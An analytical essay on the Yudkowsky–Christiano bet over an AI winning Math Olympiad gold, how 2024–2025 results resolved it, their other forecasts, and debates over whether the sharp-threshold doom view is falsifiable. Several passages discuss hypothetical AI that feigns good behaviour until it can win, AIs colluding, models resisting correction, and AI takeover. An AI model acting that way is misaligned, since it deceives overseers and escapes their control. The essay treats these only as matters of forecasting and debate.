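The bet grew out of the comments under the September 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano had written that an Olympiad win was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving programs lacked one key idea, as Go programs had before AlphaGo, and he "would not be surprised at all" if an AI won in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1% and, after more thought, the chance of a win by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. A reader pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus had it at about 8%. Yudkowsky said his own figure was at least 16%.

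Christiano then checked ten past competitions and found that four correct answers had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He raised his estimate to 8%. He kept 4% for the harder task of solving the year's most difficult problem. He decided in advance that this would be problem 6, except that it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. In February 2022 he set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, for a bet covering the competitions from 2022 to 2025.

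Several readers thought 8% was too low. One, who had won a silver medal and later served on the jury of a harder competition, argued that a program could probably already solve most of the geometry problems. It would then need only the easiest combinatorics problem and one algebra or number theory problem to win gold in a typical year. Another reader guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion.

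### The credit at stake

Yudkowsky had given a gold medal within four years a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of epistemic credit. Four years without one would earn Christiano only about 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of about 1.095. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* translated this into stakes. If both men start with 1,000 points, Christiano risks 333 and Yudkowsky risks 37. A gold medal leaves Yudkowsky ahead by 1,333 to 667, or 2 to 1. Otherwise Christiano leads by 1,037 to 963, or about 1.08 to 1.

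Nobody was likely to learn much from one such bet. By his own probabilities, Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1), and Yudkowsky could expect 0.05 by his. They would have needed 20 to 25 independent bets of this kind before either could expect to gain one bit. A question on which one man said 75% and the other 25% would have given each an expected gain of about 0.8 bits. Yudkowsky said he found it very hard to think of a question like that about the next five years.

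One reader thought that even one bit was too large an update, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. He would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 after a gold medal, and Christiano's by 1.005 without one. After a gold medal, an observer who began at even odds would then give Yudkowsky's view 51%, compared with 67% under the full bit. Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really wanted to compare their models of AI.

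### What happened in 2024 and 2025

Google DeepMind came within a point of settling the bet a year early. In 2024 its program AlphaProof and a second program for geometry solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, when gold required 29. One of the four was problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. It did not count for Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem, because problem 3 that year was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Under his rule, that made problem 3 the one that counted, and the programs failed to solve it. They also spent up to three days on some problems, far longer than the students had.

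Two experimental models, from Google and OpenAI, reached gold in July 2025 by solving problems 1 to 5 within the students' time limits. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Neither solved problem 6, which Christiano's rule selected as the hardest that year, so he was right about the hardest problem but wrong about the medal. Yudkowsky had not bet on the hardest problem. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that a prediction market on the bet had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming."

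Epoch AI argued that the medal mostly showed reliability, and attributed this to the set of problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale that puts easy ones at 5 and "brutal" ones at 50. In 2025 he rated five problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50. Only one other competition since 2000 had five problems that easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model then available to the public, had solved one of the five when allowed several attempts and had earned much of the credit on two more.

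Christiano had foreseen this kind of luck in 2022, when he pointed out that the AI would get four attempts and that one of the four competitions would probably be quite easy for a machine. He therefore thought "gold" was a noisy measure of whether machines could solve the hardest problems, which he doubted. But he had already raised his estimate to 8% for this reason, so he can't use it again to excuse the loss.

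Epoch AI's argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's bit. Epoch AI compared the medal with what people knew in the spring of 2025, when models were already close to that level. The bit depends on how the medal compares with what Christiano expected in 2021, so it covers all the progress in between. Much of that progress came in visible stages that could have served as warnings. A program from OpenAI had solved two past Olympiad problems by early 2022, AlphaProof won silver in 2024, and language models won gold in 2025. Yudkowsky won because these stages came sooner than Christiano expected, not because progress jumped.

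### How far Christiano had said he would move

Christiano had also written that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to something like 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change moves the odds from 3 to 7 to even, which implies that he considered a gold medal about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. To be consistent, he would also have had to lower his hard takeoff estimate to about 28% if no AI won, because with an 8% chance of a gold medal, the two outcomes would then average out to his original 30%.

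In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he had already written that he would move in the same direction, but somewhat less, if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so on his own terms he should have ended somewhere between 30% and 50%.

He also said that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving, it mattered little to the economy, and there was hardly any trend to extend. This seems to conflict with his plan to raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff by twenty points. He planned that increase because a win would suggest that takeoff depends on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on, "rather than a slow march of smooth ML scaling." If one big capability can be within reach but undeveloped until somebody tries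 for it, others may be too.

How the medal was won partly supports each reading. The winners were general language models from two of the richest AI companies, and OpenAI's staff said they had done little work specific to the Olympiad. That looks like mainstream research progressing faster than expected. But Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a small team had produced the result from an idea few people believed in, which is closer to what Christiano was worried about.

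### The wagers that could not pay both men

Yudkowsky later complained that they settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. The table lists the main proposals from their discussions.

| Proposed subject | Why they made no bet |
|---|---|
| World output grows 10% in one year | Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended |
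| World output doubles within four years | The same |
| Somebody spends $10 trillion training one AI model | Christiano expected the danger from AI to come first |
| Ordinary good programmers earn $10 million a year | Christiano didn't expect this either |
| Income from coding assistants grows smoothly | They found no measure of "smooth", and competition could hold income far below the value produced |
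| Graphs of model performance against size bend at the core of generality | Yudkowsky thought the dangerous system might show no jump on existing tasks |

The bets on growth came closest to agreement. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, against 3 to 4% in a normal year. Yudkowsky was willing to take the other side if they excluded recoveries from events such as a pandemic. Christiano then saw the problem and told him, "but you don't get to win until doom." In 2022 he offered a version with a date, giving more than a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, driven by automation. This was weaker than his own definition of a slow takeoff, since four years of 10% growth compound to 46% rather than a doubling.

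He also suggested that Yudkowsky could collect early, once the end was close enough to rule out four such years, for example if growth went from under 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano found this unsatisfying because Yudkowsky would still be paid only shortly before the end, under fairly arbitrary conditions.

When the stake is money, the person who expects to die can be paid in advance and enjoy the money. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of their bet, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by 2030. This doesn't work for epistemic credit, which is only useful if people know whom to believe before the event. Yudkowsky did say that he would care about being declared right six months before the end, and Christiano cared about those six months too. But Christiano guessed that everything would be clearer by then, with or without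 a bet, and Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about other people's ability to notice.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much anyone could predict. In their November exchange, Yudkowsky said that on his worldview the future is mostly unpredictable, with rare exceptions. Christiano answered that he expected to do better than Yudkowsky on practically any category of question they could specify, from computer vision to industrial robots. But each time Yudkowsky tried to name an event that would embarrass Christiano, he felt Christiano told him that the present world was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind. Yudkowsky asked, for instance, how surprising it would be if one company suddenly started selling excellent machine translation in 2022. Christiano said he would need to know how much Google spends on translation and earns from it.

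Christiano, for his part, complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy things at the end and nothing crazy beforehand, so he couldn't tell what it ruled out. In his 2022 post he added that they had looked for claims Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make some surprising predictions. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days."

### Forecasts without a wager

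Both men made forecasts in 2021 that nobody bet against, and events have since tested several of them. The results can show who is a good forecaster, but usually only one of the two men gave a number, so they mostly can't show which view of takeoff is better.

**Coding assistants.** When OpenAI's Codex was new, Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Even starting from $10 million in 2022, it would have reached only $80 million in 2025. But Anthropic announced that its coding tool Claude Code had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by November 2025, six months after its general release, and the maker of the rival tool Cursor announced the same figure that month. Together, the two products were earning about 25 times what the forecast allows for the whole field. Growing from $10 million to $2 billion in three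 years requires nearly sixfold growth each year.

Yudkowsky did better here, but only because he claimed less. He told Christiano in September 2021 that he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He also said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex or romantic chatbots. Coding was a good choice. But he and Christiano never agreed how to measure a jump, so nobody can say whether coding income made one. A single product went from nothing to $1 billion in months, while the market as a whole had been growing since 2022.

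**Nvidia.** Christiano believed that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was selling them at ten times their cost and could not continue to do so once rivals such as Google caught up. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and was happy to use the chipmaker TSMC as the comparison. He said he had lost a similar bet the year before. He was wrong again, by a wider margin. Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to about 75% three years later, so prices across the whole company went from about 2.9 times production cost to about 4 times. Between September 2021 and the end of 2025, its share price rose roughly eightfold, while TSMC's rose to about two and a half times its starting level. Fortune reported that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026.

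This miss matters more than most to the takeoff debate, because Christiano's case for gradual change relies on large profits attracting competitors who erode any lead. When he described Nvidia's markup, Yudkowsky remarked that it sounded like "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs." Christiano explained that the lead had been worth little so far because Nvidia had not sold many chips. The lead has since become enormously valuable, and competitors have taken more than five years to erode it. However, Yudkowsky said at the time that he had no forecast of his own on Nvidia, so he can't claim credit for predicting this.

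In November 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine. Christiano's median expectation was that real-time translation would be about as good as a fairly strong bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought it would probably work for speech too, but with longer delays, and that ordinary video-calling software would not yet include it. This was a good forecast, because OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation in May 2024 and Google added it to its video calls a year later.

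His business predictions were less accurate. He expected Google to have a fairly large lead, translation to cost around one cent a word, and total market revenue to be in the tens of millions of dollars a year. At OpenAI's 2024 prices, a general-purpose model could translate for a few thousandths of a cent a word. Investors valued DeepL, a specialist company, at $2 billion that May, which would be hard to justify in so small a market. In that year's main academic competition for translation systems, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general chatbot model from Anthropic, first or joint first in most language pairs.

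Yudkowsky had argued something close to this in the same exchange with Christiano. He thought GPT-3 must understand language well enough to translate very well, if somebody could find out how to use what it had learned. He doubted that the few hundred programmers working on translation were looking very hard for a way to do this. Christiano also expected the winning method to start with a big language model, but thought it would need a lot of extra training on translated sentences, probably at Google.

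Christiano gave Tesla a one in three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo a 10% chance of having spread to about half of the big American cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a driver to supervise it, and Waymo was selling rides in only a handful of cities. Christiano had given that combination about 60% (two thirds times 90%). His forecast was sensible, but it is little evidence for either side because Yudkowsky had asked the question without giving a forecast of his own.

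Yudkowsky forecast that romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before AI had "freedom-of-the-road." The analytics company Appfigures expected AI companion apps to earn about $120 million in 2025, and Waymo gave about 14 million driverless rides that year. That makes the forecast look shaky, but Christiano asked at the time whether "freedom-of-the-road" meant more than taxis and lorries, and without an answer nobody can say the forecast has failed. The companion-app figure also leaves out people who use general chatbots for romance, and the makers of those chatbots don't report that income separately.

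In the thread that led to the Math Olympiad bet, Christiano's median guess was that in five years programs would solve 10% of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and one easy type of inequality. In 2025, less than four years later, the winning models solved four of the five problems that were not pure geometry. Those were competition problems rather than the whole shortlist, but that matters little when the guess was 10% and the result was 80%. Yudkowsky had imagined shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and an Olympiad win in 2024, so he was about a year early.

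On coding, chips and mathematics, Christiano extended a modest trend or assumed that competition would have its usual effect, and AI moved faster than he predicted. He was close on self-driving cars, which have to deal with roads and regulators, and on the quality of translation, though not on how cheap it would be. His errors about speed don't refute his view that progress comes in many steps, but faster progress leaves people less time to learn from each one.

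### What each man said would count against him

Christiano said that a big application from an uncrowded field would count against his view, so it is unfair to him to claim, as people sometimes do, that neither side has ever named an observation that would decide the dispute. An application anywhere close to transformative AI would "falsify" his worldview, and even a single example a few orders of magnitude less important would be a serious challenge.

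No case so far clearly meets his test. The closest is language modelling, which the largest AI businesses grew out of. In 2021 Christiano said that it was not very competitive and was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than semiconductors. But those businesses owe more to scaling up and refining known methods than to a single clever insight, and their income has climbed steeply but did not appear from nowhere. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025.

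Christiano also said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's predictions turned out roughly as good as his own where they disagreed. Yudkowsky won the Olympiad bet but had earlier conceded a point over EfficientZero, where he had put no probability on the result in advance. There are few such cases, but the record is at least level, and in 2021 Christiano expected to be well ahead.

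Yudkowsky named observations that would favour Christiano, but he usually added that his own model allowed them. He said he would happily acknowledge that 10% growth clearly caused by AI looked like the beginning of Christiano's story. But when Christiano described a world investing trillions of dollars in AI research, largely in the hope of future profit, with revenues probably also in the trillions, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

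Yudkowsky also asked Christiano whether people could observe any sign of Yudkowsky's story before the end of the world. Christiano suggested that AI might run into obstacles on the way to human-level performance, or make a sudden jump in an area that people cared about. After they found the Olympiad disagreement, Yudkowsky called what they had "a pretty bare portfolio," with huge economic growth as an early sign of Christiano's world and a quick win at the Olympiad as an early sign of his own.

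The table collects the tests that the two men have stated, including some from their earlier exchanges.

| Observation | Whose view it favours | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky, by one bit | It happened |
| A major application comes from an uncrowded field | Yudkowsky, strongly | No clear case |
| AI research spending leaps from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in one year | Yudkowsky | Not so far |
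| Models stop improving with size and need a new design | Yudkowsky | Unclear, since developers changed their training methods before anyone found out |
| AI raises yearly world growth to 10% | Christiano | Not so far |
| A single AI project costs more than $50 billion | Christiano, slightly | Arguably yes, if data centres count |
| Trillions of dollars go into AI, with revenues to match | Christiano | Investment is approaching this, revenue is not |
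| AI takes over AI research in stages | Christiano | It has begun |

Christiano's forecast has clearly done better on investment. Tom's Hardware put the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up 77% on the year before. Much of that money is for AI, so these four companies alone come close to the world that Yudkowsky thought his model ruled out. The rise is also far smaller than the tenfold one-year jump that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view.

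The last test in the table matters most for takeoff. Christiano expected AI to automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and "hence doesn't happen." He added that he did not want to sound definite before he understood what Christiano meant.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that, by Anthropic's rating, Claude led 26% of the work of building the company's next models in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. People still supervise this work, so it falls short of what Yudkowsky doubted. But AI has taken on a large share of the research while the world carries on, which, like METR's findings at Anthropic, fits Christiano's account better than Yudkowsky's. The pace fits Christiano's account less well. The share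 doubled about every five or six weeks, and at that rate it would reach 100% in less than three months.

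## The charge that the sharp-threshold view cannot be falsified

Yudkowsky and Christiano found almost no bet that Yudkowsky could win before the end of the world. Matthew Barnett thinks people should be suspicious of such a theory. When MIRI announced in 2024 that it would campaign to shut down frontier AI development, Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, replied that its researchers rarely make novel predictions about the time before the catastrophe, "making their theories of doom appear unfalsifiable." He understood several of them to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world pauses, while his own figure was below 20%.

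Barnett argued that a model good enough to support such sweeping claims should also yield forecasts that other people can check beforehand. As far as he knew, in 20 years MIRI had made no major prediction about AI that later came true.

Barnett and colleagues make the charge more strongly in their November 2025 essay. They call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligences, though they don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They also think the book's method is closer to theology than to science, because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about idealised, immensely powerful beings that do not exist, and ends in either salvation or extinction. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, because people who hold it at least start from something they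 have observed.

The charge combines three complaints: that nobody can test the sharp-threshold view before the catastrophe, that its defenders reinterpret their old claims to fit new evidence, and that its terms are too vague to test. A theory could have one of these faults without the others.

### No test before the end

A true theory about a late event can be hard to test early. One of Barnett's opponents gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict exactly when it will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is about one in a billion billion. Physicists know this because they have watched many other such atoms. Barnett accepted that some endpoints are easier to predict than the steps before them, but he had not seen a compelling argument that AI has one predictable endpoint, let alone one in which everyone dies.

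Another critic argued that people who know how something ends can usually say something about the middle. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month, even if she can't say what colour it is. Forecasters who expected millions of Covid-19 cases by the fifth month also had an estimate for the second. By this standard, MIRI should be able to predict something about the next few years that follows from its own theory, though not everything.

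A defender replied that AI is different because some of its dangers give no early warning, which is inconvenient but not strange. An asteroid doesn't hide from telescopes, but the AI in Yudkowsky's story behaves well until it can win. He can therefore explain the lack of early signs, which most prophets of doom can't do. However, he could give the same explanation if he were wrong, so it answers an objection to his theory without adding evidence for it. The defender also agreed that hard-to-check claims made with great confidence deserve suspicion.

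MIRI's researchers grew more pessimistic over the years, and by 2022 Yudkowsky was announcing "death with dignity". One critic argued that this change shows the theory was testable. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 60% chance and would raise that to 80% after an event that has a 50% chance of happening. If the event doesn't happen, they have to lower their estimate to 40%, because the two results must average out to 60%. So if MIRI's researchers became more pessimistic because of evidence, they should be able to say what would have made them more hopeful.

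They could have changed their minds without observing anything, as mathematicians do when they find a proof. But one person who had become more pessimistic attributed the change to watching other researchers' hopes for alignment fail and seeing them learn little from it. He predicted that there would continue to be no clear theory of alignment. Anyone can check that forecast, but Mechanize's founders could make it too, since they think companies can make AI safe without a theory, by fixing problems as they appear. If it came true, we would therefore learn little about which of them is right.

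### The symmetry reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, thinks Barnett misuses the idea of falsifiability. In his view, a theory can be tested only against another theory. If MIRI and its opponents expect the same things until it is too late, nobody can test the opponents' theory either. He would say this is unfortunate for everyone who wants to know the answer but counts against neither side.

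A commenter answered with the claim that Jesus will come again. His return tomorrow would refute everyone who says he never will, but no number of ordinary days could refute the believers. Kokotajlo replied that each ordinary day is still slight evidence against them. If a believer puts the chance of a return at one in 1,000 each year, a century without one gives only about 0.14 bits of evidence for a sceptic's view over hers. Uneventful years are similarly weak evidence against the sharp-threshold view when its defenders give no date.

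Kokotajlo's argument is right about forecasts that really are the same. If Barnett's own theory makes no distinct forecast about the next five years, he can't reject MIRI's theory for making none either. He has to rely, and does rely, on his prior, the probability he gave the claim before looking at the evidence. He thinks the record of past technologies makes catastrophe unlikely, so purely theoretical arguments for it should meet a high standard. Another participant in these discussions made the same point about missing proof, saying that people who start by giving a claim a 1% probability and hear nothing that changes their minds should say they disbelieve it because "my prior is low", since a lack of good arguments for a claim is not an argument against it.

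This again raises the problem of choosing a reference class. One critic compared MIRI to religious prophets. He said that when somebody predicts a supernatural end of the world, we want to see a few smaller miracles first, because people without this rule would often have sold their possessions for nothing. Kokotajlo preferred the example of a dog in a burning room. Someone warns that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the dog will die. When the first two forecasts come true, they count against anyone who said the fire would go out, but not against someone who expected the fire to grow and thinks the dog will survive.

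Proponents of the sharp-threshold view did make risky claims. Yudkowsky and his colleagues predicted general AI when many experts thought it was impossible or centuries away. MIRI's first blog post, in 2007, argued that intelligence is powerful. A commenter drew a list of predictions from it, including that an AI without a body could act through the Internet, earn money and be charismatic. He thought these predictions had aged very well, but that nobody could have refuted them, since a charmless chatbot would not show that no AI can be charming.

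Kokotajlo complained that sceptics first denied that general AI was coming, then said it was coming but would be harmless, and now call the remaining disagreement unfalsifiable. This is a fair criticism of people who changed their position without crediting MIRI. It doesn't apply to Christiano, who also expected AI to transform the world, or to Mechanize's founders, whose business depends on it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had also made claims similar to MIRI's early ones.

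Kokotajlo suggested applying the falsifiability test to people instead of theories, by asking whether they avoid bets and specific forecasts. By that test he rated MIRI above the average intellectual, but below some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had published many detailed predictions. Yet Kokotajlo considers his views similar to MIRI's. He thinks an outcome about as bad as extinction is more likely than not, though he puts the chance of literal extinction below 50%.

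So people can expect catastrophe and still offer plenty of forecasts to check. But Kokotajlo doesn't expect the "sharp left turn" to be particularly sharp. He expects stages on the way, so he can describe them. People who expect a sudden change have less to forecast, so the lack of early tests is mainly a problem for the claim that the threshold is sharp, and less for the claim that AI is dangerous.

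### What MIRI wrote before language models

The complaint about reinterpretation is easier to examine because the old texts still exist. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Barnett collected some of them in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now consider alignment easier than they had thought.

One of the texts, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), describes a man in a wheelchair who has a device that makes any outcome he specifies come true. His mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he adds a rule against explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if it includes all of human morality.

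Many people think GPT-4 refuted this story, because GPT-4 usually understands what people mean. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface saying that the story was not about AI at all, and that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He said the story was about how complicated human values are, and therefore how complicated a goal developers would have to give an AI.

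Barnett had not claimed that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people, and said so more than once. He distinguished between three achievements:

1. An AI understands human values somewhere inside itself.
2. People have a function they can consult, which tells them how good or bad an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
3. An AI cares about what that function says.

He thought GPT-4 was on its way to the second. If you ask it whether to rescue your mother by blowing up the building, it answers no. He argued that MIRI had expected the second and third to be hard, and that the second had turned out to be easier.

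The old texts give him some support. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this fairly realistic as fictional depictions of AI go. Today's chatbots do not usually fail in that way.

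Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He expected the hard part to be getting the right thing into its preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which the machine would need but which don't solve the main problem. He added that he hadn't expected GPT-4, so he hadn't phrased his old explanations to prevent this misunderstanding.

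Some respondents questioned the value of a function that an AI can consult. One sceptic said that developers could also program an AI to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That takes very little code, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a language model is much more useful than a stranger, because it can follow the AI's whole train of thought, work at the AI's speed and perhaps have the same knowledge. This addresses the objection that the adviser would be too slow or too ignorant, but the AI still has to care about the advice.

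Another commenter explained why a better understanding of human values might not make a network more likely to care about them. Suppose a network that knows little about the world would need 1,000 bits to adopt human values as its goal, and 990 bits to adopt another goal that produces the same behaviour in training. A network that already understands the world might need only 30 and 20 bits. Human values have become much easier to specify, but the other goal is still 10 bits simpler. If each extra bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal, the other goal is 1,024 times as likely in both cases. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real network, so the argument shows only that easier specification might not help.

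A researcher on Barnett's side reasonably asked how MIRI's defenders knew that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own, and what they could observe that would show them they were wrong. One defender replied that he would accept that an exact emulation of a human brain cared about things, but that any other AI would need at least roughly human-level ability, including the ability to pursue goals independently. His answer gives the claim some testable content, but it also means that good behaviour in the weaker systems studied so far would hardly count as evidence against it.

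The accusation of reinterpretation mostly fails when applied to the difference between knowing and caring. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, says that a system must pursue its developers' intentions as well as be smart enough to work them out. It illustrated this with the example of contraception before there were any chatbots whose behavior needed explaining away. The agenda also says that people could not write out all their intentions by hand, but that a system might learn them from data, as image-recognition programs learn to identify cats. Language models did something like this.

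Barnett's argument is stronger on timing. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 does before it could match humans at science in general, and he called this an update to some of their models. In 2010, Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to another writer's claim that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

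Bensinger and Barnett disagree about what that remark shows. Bensinger thinks it shows at most that Yudkowsky expected slower progress on language, not that he considered language a large part of alignment. Another commenter took the exchange to mean that AI would get from understanding English to controlling the Earth within a few decades, in which case the forecast has not failed. The phrase "modestly harder" is too vague to show which reading is right.

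The timing of language ability is better evidence about how sharp the threshold is than about how hard alignment is. Language models have understood ordinary requests for several years, and developers have already used them to check other models and do some alignment research. Developers would have had no time for this if machines had learned to understand people only just before becoming dangerous. Gradualists expect this kind of precursor, though neither side had published a probability for it.

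Critics also mention the older expectations that a small group would write the first general AI and that clever algorithms would matter more than computing power. Kokotajlo thought the critics were being unfair about algorithms, which he credited with about half of recent progress. Crox's figures imply a similar share, about 46% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. But most of these algorithmic gains came from well-funded companies improving large networks, which is not what Yudkowsky had in mind.

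Barnett later agreed with a reader who called his 2023 post important but badly executed, and said his careless wording had invited misreadings. His simpler version was that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal rigidly, whatever the consequences, and that chatbots do not behave like that. Another reader thought the whole community, himself included, had changed its mind between 2007 and 2023, and that middle-aged people find it hard to notice when they change their minds. Yudkowsky says the 2007 story is not about AI, which this reader found implausible. The reader seems right, although the story can be about AI without making the particular claim that Yudkowsky denies.

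### Whether the terms are too vague

Barnett said he finds it hard to respond to MIRI's arguments because they rely on analogies. His example was MIRI's comparison between a superintelligence and the chess program Stockfish, which he challenged with questions that have clear answers in chess but not for the future of AI. He asked whether people and a general AI would be playing a game that only one side can win, why all humans would form one player and all AIs the other, whether the AI would want to win at all, and whether "winning" meant getting more resources than people or killing them.

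Some of his questions have answers elsewhere in MIRI's writings. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with almost any goal would want resources and that several AIs might collude. A vivid comparison may also help a reader understand an argument stated properly elsewhere. S.K., who annotated the Mechanize essay, condensed the book's argument into a few sentences per chapter without much difficulty. So the claim that there is only allegory is too strong.

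Vagueness matters more where a term decides what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky would not list in advance the innovations he considers fundamental, and nobody has said how sharp a left turn must be to count as one. The term "alien drives", in the book's list of six incidents, is also vague. But Barnett and colleagues' alternative, "human drives", is at least as loose. Humans have been saints, mass murderers, flatterers and cheats, so almost anything a chatbot trained on human writing does will resemble something a human has done. Their account of how companies make AI safe has a similar weakness. If every failure that people survive is counted as a problem that somebody observed and patched, only a failure that nobody survives would count against the account.

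### Probabilities that nobody can check

Vague terms are only one obstacle to testing these claims. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay on "P(doom)" (the probability that AI causes a catastrophe), argues that no such estimate can be falsified, whether high or low. Its model of a good probability is John Graunt's 1662 estimate, based on London parish death records, that 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check his sums, and the next year's records could have proved him wrong.

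By contrast, no outcome could refute someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, because that estimate allows for both catastrophe and a good outcome. Cosmos Institute reports that published estimates range from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky), and that AI researchers in one survey gave an average of about 14%. Good forecasters earn trust by making hundreds of predictions and checking how often they come true, but nobody can do that for human extinction. On this argument, Barnett's "below 20%" is as untestable as MIRI's "above 80%".

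The argument goes a little too far, because a single event can still favour one forecaster over another. If somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and people survived, a forecaster who gave survival 80% would outscore one who gave it 5% by 4 bits. The other result would favour the pessimist, but nobody would survive to observe it. An optimist's unbroken record of correctly predicting survival is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, just as reports from only the jumpers who landed safely are a poor way to judge parachutes.

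Cosmos Institute recommends that researchers make smaller claims that could be shown to be false, such as that a certain kind of training will produce deception, or that models above some level of ability will resist correction. Such claims would also help researchers compare the sharp-threshold and gradualist views, because both sides could assign a probability to each one. But its essay is right that nobody has a model that turns such results into a probability of extinction.

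### Popper and Bayes

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and that scientists should look for them. The sharp-threshold view meets this standard in principle. If a superintelligence built with today's methods ran for years while people stayed in charge, Yudkowsky would be wrong. But MIRI considers that experiment suicidal. The gradualist view rules out an AI that takes over the world without weaker but useful systems coming first, and people would also learn of such an AI too late.

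Popper also noticed that a claim that something exists is harder to refute than a claim that it doesn't. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans refutes the claim that a black one exists somewhere. "There will one day be a sudden jump" is therefore harder to refute than "There will be no sudden jump," which gives gradualists an advantage by Popper's standard, provided they accept smaller jumps as tests.

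The Bayesian account behind the likelihood ratios used so far doesn't need to separate science from theology. Kokotajlo pointed out that observations hardly ever contradict a theory outright. Even standard cosmology allows a tiny chance of almost any experience. But vagueness still counts against a theory, because a vague theory has to divide its probability among many outcomes.

This explains what is wrong with defending a theory by saying it was always compatible with the evidence. Suppose one theory allows ten equally likely orders in which AI's abilities could arrive, and a rival gives 40% to the order that occurs. Both are compatible with the result, but the rival gains 2 bits over the first theory because it gave that result four times the probability. Bensinger's admission suggests that MIRI's theory, or at least MIRI's use of it, gave a low probability to language arriving so far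 ahead of science.

Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted GPT-4, so no rival view had earned credit for doing so. That fits awkwardly with his 2021 remark that Dario Amodei had clearly predicted both GPT-2 and GPT-3. But Amodei's success doesn't earn credit for gradualists in general, and Barnett and colleagues give no earlier forecast of their own that they could claim credit for.

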